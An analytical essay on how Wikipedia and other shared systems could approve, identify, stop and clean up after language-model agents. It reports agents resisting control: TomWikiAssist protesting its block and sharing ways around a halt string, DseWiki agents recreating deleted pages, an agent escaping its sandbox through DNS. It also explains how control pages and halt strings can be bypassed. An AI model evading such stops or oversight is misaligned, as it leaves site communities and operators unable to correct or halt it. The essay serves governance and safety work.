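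An earlier Utah pilot was divided more carefully, by class of drug. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own, and about 10% of later renewals are reviewed at random. Starting again with each class is sensible because good results with one kind of drug may not carry over to another.

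Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported in January. At that rate, physicians reviewing 250 renewals would disagree with two or three on average, and there would be only an 8% chance that they disagreed with none.

Although the pilot was carefully staged, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it in April 2026. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) is the state's reply. Wikipedia's practice of asking the community before testing a program would be useful here too.

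### Staged release on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors have considered this idea before. In another discussion on the bot policy's talk page, in August 2008, an editor called Franamax proposed three levels for bots: a trial of a fixed number of edits, then a limit of ten edits a minute for most tasks, and finally speeds limited only by server load for bots with overwhelming support. Carl thought this unnecessary, partly because editors can undo a faulty bot's edits very quickly with automated tools. That is a fair answer for a script, because once somebody has seen one of its mistakes, the others are usually obvious.

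In the first stage for an agent, a person could approve each edit before the agent saves it. In the second, the agent would edit without prior approval, and people would check every edit afterwards. Then people would check a random sample for as long as the agent ran. Someone other than the operator should draw the sample, which anyone could do because every account's edits are public.

Utah's 10% rule is the wrong kind for Wikipedia, because how much a sample can show depends on the number of edits checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. If an agent makes 200 edits a month, a 10% sample is 20 edits, and even if all of them are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 14%. If it makes 100,000, volunteers would have to check 10,000. It would be better to check a fixed number each month, perhaps 100, drawn separately from each type of article or edit, as Doctronic's pilot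 does with classes of drugs.

Sampling also catches changes that come after approval, though slowly. If an agent's error rate rises from almost nothing to 1%, a monthly sample of 100 edits has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, so the change could easily go unseen for a month or two. A quicker test is to give the agent the same pages repeatedly. *GardenBench* does something similar with models, asking the same questions at the same time each day to detect drift. An operator could keep copies of 50 pages, run the agent on them every morning without saving the results, and look into any that changed. Passing would not show that the agent was right about new pages, but failing would be an early sign that the provider had altered the model.

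### Who has time to check

A reviewer can see whether a link works in thirty seconds, but needs longer to see whether a source supports a sentence. If each source check takes five minutes, checking 100 edits would take more than eight hours, and checking the 2,995 edits needed to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about 250 hours. The Bot Approvals Group consists of volunteers, and an agent's operator could send them that much work in an afternoon.

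During ClueBot NG's trial, Karlsen wanted individual replies to reports of false positives, as Wikipedia gives for its edit filters. Crispy1989 answered that the bot's three operators could not do it. One had a spouse, two jobs and school, another spent most of the available time on the training data, and the third did not know the program well enough. They sent the reports to an interface where volunteers could classify them. Karlsen also suggested running the bot without saving its edits until it was more accurate. Crispy1989 thought nobody would volunteer to check the output of a bot that was not doing anything useful.

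Nolla can charge patients for its service, starting at $4.99 a month, and the state's agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. Wikipedia has no such income from bots, so it has to ration checking or make operators supply it. Its bot policy already requires bots to run at a rate that permits review, and editors could do both by applying that rule literally to agents. An agent might make ten new edits for every edit that somebody other than its operator had checked, and stop when the checking stopped. It would then keep editing only if people found it useful enough to check its work.

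The operator would still have to do most of the checking during the trial, as the policy requires of every operator. An agent's competence makes that checking less reliable, because a person who has read 40 good edits in a row is unlikely to read the next ten as carefully. Jacobs relaxed in much the same way with TomWikiAssist.

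## Operator responsibility and the identification of agents

Bryan Jacobs stopped checking TomWikiAssist's work closely after its first few articles, but under Wikipedia's bot policy he remained responsible for every edit it made. That responsibility does not depend on how much a program decides for itself. Operator responsibility therefore looks easier to apply to language-model agents than the requirements for approval and trials, because a person can answer for an agent just as one can for a script. But it assumes that one person is in charge, that other editors can find that person, and that the person could have foreseen what the program did.

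### What an operator owes

A Wikipedia bot must have its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot" so that anyone can see that a program made the edits. Its user page must prominently identify the operator's account, and Wikipedia treats both accounts as belonging to the same person. People may edit Wikipedia without registering, but they must register before running a bot so that others can reach them.

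Operators should be editors in good standing when they apply, and they must answer questions promptly and politely for as long as the bot runs. They should reply from their own accounts, not the bot's. They may also offer an email address or a page on another site, but these cannot replace a talk page, partly because email can reveal a person's identity. Operators who can't be sure of answering questions must find others who will.

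If a bot malfunctions, its operator must repair the damage. Anyone who runs a bot without approval, or uses an approved bot for an unapproved task, risks a block and further sanctions. If an administrator neglects a bot that has administrator powers, this counts as misuse of the administrator's own powers. A bot's approval lapses when neither the bot nor its operator has been active on the site for two years. Approval does not lapse under this rule if the bot keeps editing after its operator has left, although the operator would be breaking the duty to answer messages.

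This responsibility is to a community and has no legal force. Wikipedia's editors can't fine anyone or award damages, and at worst they can stop an operator from editing. That was a real penalty for most operators of scripted bots, who had to be experienced editors to get approval. Somebody who has never edited under their own account loses almost nothing, and a company whose agents end up editing the site during a test loses even less.

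### Could the operator have known?

Operators have a duty to repair damage whether or not they expected it, though blaming them for a model's unexpected choice can seem unfair. Nobody foresaw the bug that made CyberBot II delete parts of references, and its developer still had to fix it. The same duty applies to agents, even though their mistakes are harder to find and correct.

Sanctions for neglect, by contrast, imply that the operator should have done better, so it helps to ask what kind of trouble the operator could have foreseen. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is at fault when it knocks over a child, even without knowing which child it would be. Jacobs expected his agent to make mistakes. He could hardly have predicted that it would accuse an editor of harassment, but he could have predicted that an unsupervised program with a Wikipedia account would eventually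 post something he would not have approved.

A fair test of neglect would compare the operator's supervision with what the agent could do. If an agent can only suggest archived copies to a script, its operator could reasonably check a sample of its suggestions once a week. An operator who gives an agent a web browser, full editing access and a vague goal should read nearly everything it posts.

The operator's duty to answer questions is harder to apply to agents. When an editor asks why a script changed a reference, its operator can find the reason in the code. An agent's operator may have only the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong. An agent can also answer its messages itself, often faster and more politely than a person would. The rule against replying from the bot's account was minor for scripts but is important for agents, because an editor who gets a fluent reply can't tell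 whether a person has read the complaint, and an agent's promise to do better doesn't commit anyone to anything.

### Several parties, one operator

An agent's behaviour depends on more people than a script's usually does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the parties involved, and the table applies its definitions to the agents that have appeared on Wikipedia.

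| Party | Role | TomWikiAssist | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the system its instructions | Bryan Jacobs | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Operates the system and serves it to users | Probably Anthropic, which sells access to Claude | OpenAI |
| Developer | Trains the model or builds the software around it | Anthropic and the makers of OpenClaw | OpenAI |
| Compute provider | Supplies the hardware | Unknown | Probably Microsoft, judging by the addresses on DseWiki |
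| Tool or service provider | Runs a site or tool that the agent uses | The Wikimedia Foundation | The Wikimedia Foundation, DseWiki and others |

Xqbot and DarknessBot ran the same code on Wikipedia, but each had its own operator, who answered for its edits. By that precedent, Jacobs was the operator of TomWikiAssist, even though Anthropic trained the model.

The policy also suggests that operators let editors control a bot through a settings page, but says the operator remains fully responsible for the bot's edits. Anyone who can write a web page may be able to influence an agent that reads it. By the same reasoning, the operator would be responsible for an edit that a stranger tricked the agent into making.

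The precedent is a weaker guide to fixing faults. Bot operators who shared code could read and change it. Jacobs could change his agent's instructions and the software around the model, but not Claude itself. If a model tends to invent sources, every agent built on it will have the same problem, and only the model's developer can correct the model. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same ways. Wikipedia's editors would see ten faulty agents from ten operators, and could block them all without reaching the company that could correct the fault.

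In 2026, operators were not harder to find when control was divided. At least three parties shaped what TomWikiAssist did, yet editors learned its operator's name within about a week. OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer of its agents, so blame did not have to be divided, but the Wikimedia Foundation took months to connect the agents to the company and still says only that it believes they were OpenAI's.

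### When an agent names its operator

Editors learned Jacobs's name because the agent volunteered it. Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against revealing users' real identities. The Wikipedian raises the questions of whether any person is responsible for such a disclosure and whether it matters if the name is correct, since an agent could make one up.

The bot policy suggests an answer to the first question. All of Wikipedia's policies apply to a bot's account, and the operator is responsible for what it posts. If the agent names its operator correctly, the operator has in effect revealed their own identity, though probably by accident. If it names someone else, the operator is responsible for exposing or falsely accusing a third person, which is worse. Editors reading the talk page can't tell which has happened, so they should not repeat the name or try to find the person.

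Editors can ask which account runs an agent without asking for the operator's legal name. The policy requires only a link to the operator's Wikipedia account, and most people on Wikipedia use pseudonyms. The editor who wanted Jacobs's LinkedIn and GitHub accounts was asking for more than that.

An agent's statement about who operates it should not be accepted on its own, because the agent could name an innocent editor's account. The owner of that account would have to confirm the link by posting from it. Wikipedia already requires any bot whose edits are directed by other editors to verify their identity in a way that is hard to fake, and the same standard would be sensible here.

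### Undeclared agents and bot-like editing

If nobody declares an agent, editors have no operator to write to and can judge only the edits. The policy's passage on bot-like editing lets them do that only when faulty or unwanted edits are also fast or numerous. It also says that editing quickly, particularly for a short time, is not disruptive in itself.

An agent could make ten edits a day, each citing a source that does not exist, without editing unusually fast. An operator could run 50 such agents from 50 accounts and make more than 180,000 edits a year, while each account would look like a fairly active volunteer. Secretly running many accounts would break other rules, but editors would first have to notice that the accounts had the same operator.

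Wikipedia could drop the condition about speed and scale and let administrators act on the errors alone. This would catch slow agents, but also careless newcomers, who make some of the same errors and may improve with help. As a compromise, it could ask any account with a pattern of machine-like errors to explain how it is making its edits, and block it if it does not answer. This would have caught HermeneuticMind, which ignored every warning, but an agent that can hold a conversation would pass easily.

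The policy already has a lower threshold for page creation. Any large-scale automated creation of articles needs approval, and although editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages. An agent working at an ordinary pace could reach that number in a month.

Agents that only read pages are even harder to identify because they don't need an account. The policy forbids bots from downloading large parts of Wikipedia one page at a time, but such a bot leaves a trace only in the server logs and has no user page where its operator could be named.

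### Why declare an agent?

An operator who declares an unapproved agent is inviting a block. TomWikiAssist admitted what it was and HermeneuticMind did not, and administrators blocked both.

A little algebra shows how strong the temptation to stay quiet can be. Let V be the value to the operator of having the agent edit, a the chance of approval for a declared agent, and c the trouble of applying. Let d be the chance that editors catch an undeclared agent before it has been any use, and s the extra penalty for concealment. Declaring is then the better choice when

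aV − c > (1 − d)V − ds

If applying is easy and concealment carries no extra penalty, this condition simplifies to a + d > 1, where a is the chance of approval and d is the chance that editors catch an undeclared agent. An operator with a 30% chance of approval would declare the agent only if editors caught more than 70% of undeclared ones. An agent that writes articles has almost no chance of approval under the March 2026 guideline, so no rate of detection would make declaring it worthwhile.

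This assumes that operators care only about getting their agent onto the site, but many are more honest than that. Most operators of scripted bots declared them and got the advantages of a bot flag in return. Still, the formula suggests where the rules could change.

Wikipedia could raise a by approving agents for narrow tasks, such as repairing links through a script, so that honest operators have something to apply for. Raising s is difficult when operators can easily create new accounts, but editors who discover concealment could hold it against the operator's main account. The policy already tells administrators to use a soft block on suspected unapproved bots, which leaves the operator free to edit from another account. For declared agents, administrators could add an invitation to request approval for a narrower task.

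Developers can affect disclosure too. Jacobs had not declared TomWikiAssist, but the agent told the truth when a volunteer asked what it was. If developers train models to answer that question honestly, disclosure depends less on the operator's motives, although it still requires somebody to ask and the agent to reply.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about what their agents do. OpenAI confirmed its agents' activity on DseWiki only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing, and that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anybody. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that deals with AI companies, told them to report incidents involving their models and to fix any harm. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during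 testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A duty to report works better than goodwill because it penalises silence, whereas voluntary disclosure mostly brings a company bad publicity.

### What identifiers, logs and registers can establish

Two years before the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify, Chan and colleagues examined ways to do this. They call the aim visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. To achieve it, they consider agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

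An agent identifier indicates whether an agent is taking part in an interaction and, if so, which one. It is broader than a watermark, which is a hidden mark in generated text or images, because it also covers what an agent does with outside tools and websites. An agent that changes a date in an article produces too little text for a watermark, but its request to the site could still carry an identifier.

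A plain label is not enough, because anyone could have picked the account names on DseWiki that referred to OpenAI. Cryptographic signatures would solve this. The company would sign each request its agents send with a secret key and publish a matching public key, which a website's software could use to check the signature. The Foundation could then have searched its logs for one company's signature instead of conducting an investigation. It could also have set rules in advance, such as letting signed agents read at a limited speed and refusing their edits unless they had approval.

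A signature proves that a request came from a particular company's agent, but an unsigned request could come from any agent or person. HermeneuticMind's operator, if it had one, deliberately routed its traffic through household connections, so it would not have added a signature. Agents may also start other agents to do part of their work, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no methods for determining when this has happened. An identifier on the original agent would not necessarily appear on the agents it started.

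Activity logs would record what an agent did, which matters because the parties involved see different amounts of its activity. Chan and colleagues explain that the deployer generally has access to everything the system outputs, while the provider of a tool or site sees only what concerns its own service. Wikipedia's page history is an excellent log of what TomWikiAssist did on Wikipedia, but it can't show whether Jacobs prompted the agent's blog posts or whether the text string stopped it in early March. Jacobs or Anthropic might have records that would settle both questions.

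Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that companies should also preserve agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). These records would help investigators follow an agent's steps, but they are weaker evidence of why it took them.

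Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens. The deployer is in the best position to do it. DseWiki's moderators saw only the messages on their own pages, but OpenAI could have seen thousands of its agents writing to a public website that it had never meant them to use.

Registration would connect an identifier with a person or company that is responsible for it. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026 that would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents. It would also make agents act somewhat like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The draft is mainly about agents that shop and book trips for consumers. Wikipedia already has the kind of register it needs in its archive of approved bots, but the archive lists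 only operators who chose to apply.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identifier | Which company's agent made a request | Whether an unsigned request came from a person | Whoever runs the agent |
| Activity log | What the agent did, including on other sites | Why the model did it | The deployer or user, who must keep the log and release it |
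| Real-time monitoring | That an agent is misbehaving now | Misbehaviour that the monitor does not look for | Usually the deployer |
| Registration | Who answers for an identifier | Whether a site wants that agent's edits | Operators, and a body that runs the register |

Each of these measures has drawbacks. Deployers may choose not to store what users type, to protect their privacy, and an identifier that led straight to a person would conflict with Wikipedia's use of pseudonyms. Car number plates are a better model, because any passer-by can read one but only the licensing authority can look up the owner. Chan and colleagues also worry that the measures could concentrate power. If sites accepted only agents that a few large companies vouched for, people who build their own would be shut out. Chan and colleagues want more research on the measures before they are adopted.

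### The law in late 2026

A Wikipedia block matters little to a company, so the victims of agents have begun to turn to the law. Members of the Trump administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc, summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame. The main American hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

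Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at the Senate hearing. He argued that state tort law, which lets people sue over harm, is flexible enough to apply to new situations, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But he agreed that intent could be an obstacle in criminal cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful. The two professors may therefore disagree less than it seems, since tort law can hold a careless company liable but might leave nobody liable for harm caused by a careful company's agent.

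In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bot Mutiny, a nonprofit has since sued OpenAI, arguing that the breach broke California's hacking law.

None of the proposals in Congress is law yet, and they would divide responsibility differently. A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover an agent that writes bad encyclopedia articles.

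Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concentrates on developers, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. It would also require companies to report incidents and let states pass stronger protections (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier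 Senate draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care but overridden state AI laws.

The liability standard would affect what a site like Wikipedia had to prove. If the Foundation sued OpenAI over the partial outage of its query service in May, a recklessness standard would require it to show that OpenAI had ignored a serious risk it knew about, while ordinary negligence would require it to show that a reasonable company would have taken more care. Strict liability would remove both requirements, but the Foundation would still have to prove that the agents caused the outage. It has said so far only that their traffic may have contributed, so better logs might help it more than a stricter law.

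Europe is having a similar argument. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who is among those calling for new rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on companies that make general-purpose models, including through fines. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considers the act sufficient for autonomous agents. But a fine does not compensate a site that had to clean up after an agent, and some of the recent incidents happened during testing, before the companies had sold anybody a product.

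### Who should answer for an agent

The operator chose the task, gave the agent its tools and can switch it off. Those choices explain most of what went wrong with TomWikiAssist, since nobody would have been reading its articles even if the model had been more careful. Making the operator responsible also gives the person best placed to supervise the agent a reason to do so.

Only developers can correct a fault in the model, and they can learn about it from many users at once. They can usually also pay for the damage, which a hobbyist may be unable to do. Hawley compares AI agents to any other product whose maker is responsible for reckless design. The comparison is weaker when an operator has given a model powerful tools that the model's developer knew nothing about, and also when the developer has let people download the model and so can no longer monitor or update the copies.

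Sharing liability according to what each party controlled seems fairest, and it is roughly what Hawley and Murphy propose. But the operator can blame the model and the developer can blame the instructions, while the damaged site has seen too little of the agent's activity to know who is right. It would be better to let the site claim from either of them and leave the two to divide the cost. Where a company is testing its own agents, as OpenAI was, it is both operator and developer, so it would bear the whole cost.

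Wikipedia should keep its existing rule that the person running an account answers for its edits. Volunteers can't investigate whether a bad edit came from the prompt, the software or the model, and under this rule they don't have to. The rule fails when they can't find that person, but deployers could help with this without revealing anyone's name. An editor would send the deployer a complaint quoting the agent's identifier, and the deployer would forward it to its customer and report whether the customer had replied. Customers who ignored complaints could lose access to the model, which most would miss more than a Wikipedia account. This would not work for operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

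## Stopping an agent and undoing its edits

A company can stop a customer's agent by cutting off the customer's access to the model, but Wikipedia's editors can't make a company do that. They have their own ways of stopping a program, which they developed mostly for scripts that went wrong by accident. Some of these work only if the program or its operator cooperates, which mattered little with most scripted bots but matters a great deal with agents.

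### How editors stop a bot

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an editor who notices a small fault should write to the operator. If the bot is causing a significant problem, the editor should try its stop button or control page, then discuss the problem with the operator. If the bot has no such control, or the problem is urgent, the editor should ask for a block at the administrators' noticeboard and tell the operator about the request.

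Editors can also ask for a review of a bot's approval. The review can end the approval, add conditions to it or remove the bot flag. A bot that loses its flag can still edit, but its edits appear in recent changes again, so more people see them.

A control page is a wiki page that a bot reads before it acts. The bot runs while the page contains an agreed word, such as "on", and stops if somebody changes the word. According to Wikipedia's *User:cyberbot I*, each of that bot's many jobs has a switch on one central page. For its tasks outside English Wikipedia, only this switch works, and the bot reverts any attempt to turn a task off on the task's own page. The operator also asks administrators to block the bot if it is malfunctioning or causing harm.

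Editors can add a "nobots" tag to a single page to tell bots not to edit it. According to Wikipedia's documentation, bots do not have to obey the tag, and whether they do depends on their functions, their owners and the terms of their approval.

| Control | Who can use it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobots" tag | Anyone who can edit the page | The bot's code |
| Stop button or control page | Any editor, unless an administrator has protected the page | The bot's code |
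| Message to the operator | Anyone | The operator's goodwill |
| Block | Any administrator | The host alone |
| Removal of the bot flag | A bureaucrat | The host alone, but the account can still edit |

With scripts, controls that depended on code or goodwill were usually good enough. A bug in a bot's reference handling normally does not affect the code that checks the control page. Operators also wanted to keep their approval.

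### Control pages and halt strings

An operator can easily give an agent a control page by telling the agent, in its prompt, to check the page before every edit. But the run may be very long, and the model may not follow the instruction at every step.

The better way is to put the check in the agent's harness. Before sending any edit to Wikipedia, the harness reads the control page and stops if the word has changed. The model can't skip this step, so the control page works as well as it does for a script, as long as the agent has no other way to edit. An agent with a web browser might get around the check by trying the browser after its editing tool returns an error.

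The harness should check only for the agreed word and keep the rest of the page from the model, because the model might treat that text as instructions. Operators also have to decide who may change the word. If anyone can, a vandal can switch off a bot that reverts vandalism. If only administrators can, the page adds little, because they can already block the bot. One solution is to let any registered editor turn the agent off but only its operator turn it back on. The harness could enforce this by checking the page history.

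Other editors still depend on the operator to build this check and leave it in place. The Bot Approvals Group could require the check and test it during the trial by changing the word without warning, but this would not cover agents whose operators never apply for approval.

Halt strings, like the one that editors posted for TomWikiAssist, are weaker still. A string works only on agents built on one company's models, and an operator can get around it by filtering it out of incoming text or switching to another model. TomWikiAssist's operator had changed its code by the time the string failed. Agents can also share ways around a string, as TomWikiAssist did in a post on Moltbook, according to Malwarebytes.

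A string may also stop programs nobody meant to stop, such as a reader's assistant summarising the discussion. Any editor can post one without justifying it, whereas an administrator's block goes into a public log, and under Wikipedia's blocking policy, editors who think it improper can ask for a review. Posting a string takes a few seconds and may work on a careless operator's agent, but editors should still ask for a block.

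### What a block stops and what it misses

MediaWiki refuses edits from a blocked account, whatever program sends them. Administrators can also limit a block to certain pages. If the community approved an agent only to suggest changes on talk pages, an administrator could block it from editing articles, and this limit would not depend on the agent's prompt. Such a block would fit the blocking policy, which describes blocks as a way to prevent damage, not as a punishment.

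When a block makes MediaWiki refuse a script's edit, the script tries again or gives up, depending on its code. An agent's harness passes the refusal to the model, which can then choose any action the agent's tools allow. TomWikiAssist responded to its block with complaints and blog posts, and agents on DseWiki made backup pages when moderators deleted theirs.

The soft block that administrators use for suspected unapproved bots also allows the operator to move to a new account. That is fair to a volunteer who ran a script without permission, but it may also let an agent with a web browser register again.

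Administrators can block internet addresses as well as accounts. Blocking addresses would work quite well against agents running in data centres, because few volunteers edit from there. Nearly all the suspected agent edits on DseWiki, for example, came from Microsoft's cloud addresses. It would work badly against HermeneuticMind, whose traffic came through household connections. Blocking those addresses could shut out the people who live there, and the account could switch to other addresses.

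A blocked account can normally still edit its talk page so that it can appeal. An agent can use this access to keep arguing with almost no effort, while volunteers spend time reading its replies. For declared agents, administrators could remove talk-page access at the time of the block, because the operator can appeal from a separate account. If administrators only suspect that an account is an agent, they should leave its talk page open, because a person blocked by mistake would need it to appeal.

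A block also does not limit heavy reading, like the traffic that preceded the May outage. Only the Wikimedia Foundation can slow or refuse such requests, and it must identify them first.

### Stopping the model

A company that runs a model can stop an agent on every site at once, because the agent can't choose another action without the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that does this for the company's research. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

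凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model being trained and raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because of a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

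This stop works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software fails closed, meaning it refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A control page on Wikipedia fails closed only if the bot's author wrote the code that way, and operators of agents should make their stops fail closed.

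The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the agent, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after another two and a half hours. A bot making 20 edits a minute would make about 12 edits in 35 seconds and 3,000 in two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops jobs automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

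People outside OpenAI cannot trigger these stops. DseWiki's moderators could only delete pages and wait. Control Room covers only research, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate means of taking its public services offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but unwanted posts on a programming wiki would probably not qualify.

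Giving outsiders a general stop button would be unwise, because anyone could use it to shut down a competitor's agents. It would be safer to let a website's owner prove control of the site, much as owners already do for search engines, and have the developer then keep its agents away from it. A malicious request could affect only the requester's own site. OpenAI could have done this for DseWiki in June, before anyone had worked out why the agents were there. This system would not help with an operator who runs a downloaded model.

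### What it costs to undo the edits

Stopping a bot late was tolerable on Wikipedia because anyone can find an edit in the public page history and reverse it. FrescoBot and another bot undid each other's work for more than two years before anybody noticed, with little harm. But reversing edits is easy only if editors can tell which ones to reverse.

Suppose a bot makes 20 edits a minute, the customary limit, and somebody stops it after two hours and 2,400 edits. If it is a script that damages every reference containing a quotation mark, and a tenth of the pages have such a reference, 240 edits are bad. They all have the same fault, so the operator can write a second script to find and repair them, which would take 12 minutes to run at the same speed. If the operator is away, another editor can use a script to undo all 2,400 edits without reading any of them.

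Now suppose an agent with a broad task made the 2,400 edits, each one different, and 5% of them, or 120, are wrong. People have to read all 2,400 to find those 120. This takes 20 hours at thirty seconds per edit, but 200 hours if they need five minutes per edit to check a source. Unreliable citations, which a Wikipedia volunteer discusses in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), need the longer check.

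Editors could also undo everything unread, which a script can do just as easily when the edits differ. They would then lose the good edits too. Let e be the share of edits that are wrong, g the time a volunteer would need to redo a good edit by hand, and r the time needed to check an edit. Undoing everything costs less than reading everything when

(1 − e)g < r

The table applies this to 2,400 edits, 5% of them wrong. The times per edit are only guesses.

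| Kind of edit | Time to check one | Time to redo one by hand | Reading them all | Good work lost by undoing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a dead link | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 20 hours | 114 hours |
| Small change of wording | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 40 hours | 19 hours |
| New passage with a source | 5 minutes | None, because the community does not want it | 200 hours | None |

Editors should therefore check the link repairs and undo the wording changes. The new passages are the easiest to deal with because the March 2026 guideline bars them even if they are accurate, so editors can remove them all without checking which sentences are true.

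Undoing edits in bulk fills people's watchlists a second time. Under the bot policy, reverting a cosmetic edit is also a cosmetic edit, and editors should usually report the problem to the operator instead. Restoring the font tags that MalnadachBot replaced would have annoyed the same people again.

Edits also become harder to undo as time passes. Editors can roll back an account's work with one click only if nobody else has edited the page since. Suppose other people edit each page once a month on average, at random times. If somebody stops the fast bot after two hours, other people will have edited only about three of its 2,400 pages. If an agent edits ten different pages a day for three months, other people will have edited about 68% of its 900 pages by the end. MediaWiki can often remove an old edit and keep the later ones, but if a later edit changed the same passage, somebody has to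 fix the page by hand. A slow agent that nobody notices for months can therefore leave volunteers more work than a fast bot stopped within hours.

Tying an agent's speed to the rate at which people check its edits would also limit the clean-up. If it had to stop whenever 100 of its edits were waiting to be checked, volunteers would never have to read more than 100 to find its recent mistakes. The operator would have to build this limit into the harness, but Wikipedia could enforce a cruder one itself, because its edit filters can restrict how many edits an account makes in a given period.

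Reverting an edit does not undo everything it caused. People may have read a false statement or copied it elsewhere before anyone removed it. Outside wikis, an agent may take actions that have no earlier version to restore, such as sending an email. Wikipedia's editors could reverse every change that TomWikiAssist made to an article, but they could not remove its blog post about them.

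## Code repositories, chat networks and workplaces

MediaWiki keeps every version of every page, so editors can reverse an agent's edits as easily as a person's. Much of what made scripted bots manageable was, like this page history, a feature of the site rather than of the bots. Agents, however unpredictable, may therefore be manageable in other shared systems that have the same features.

Four features of the host system matter most. Wikipedia has three of them: a public log of every change, an easy way to reverse changes, and a community with the authority to refuse edits and block accounts. Most of Wikipedia lacks the fourth, a gate that holds each change until somebody accepts it, so the Bot Approvals Group has to judge a bot's task in advance.

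| System | Public log | Cheap reversal | Community that can refuse | Gate before changes take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | Yes | On few pages |
| Open-source code repository | Yes | Yes, until users install the change | Yes, the maintainers | Yes |
| Libera.Chat | The network keeps none | No | Yes, channel operators and staff | For joining a channel, not for each message |
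| A company's own systems | Private, if the company keeps one | For documents, usually; for emails and payments, often not | The employer alone | If the company builds one |

### Code repositories

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, usually on GitHub, which records every version of every file. Outsiders can't change the code directly. They propose changes in a pull request, which has no effect until a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, merges it.

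In code repositories, maintainers approve each contribution, whereas Wikipedia approves each bot task. A maintainer only has to decide whether one finished change is good, and doesn't need to know what the agent will do next. An operator could even tell an agent to improve the project however it likes, because no change would take effect without a maintainer's approval. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group could not sensibly approve such an open-ended task.

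Checking contributions takes maintainers' time. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes contributions easier to produce without automatically making them easier to check. Bad edits that nobody has time to check stay in Wikipedia's articles, while unchecked contributions to a repository wait in a queue. The queue is safer, but it also delays good work from people.

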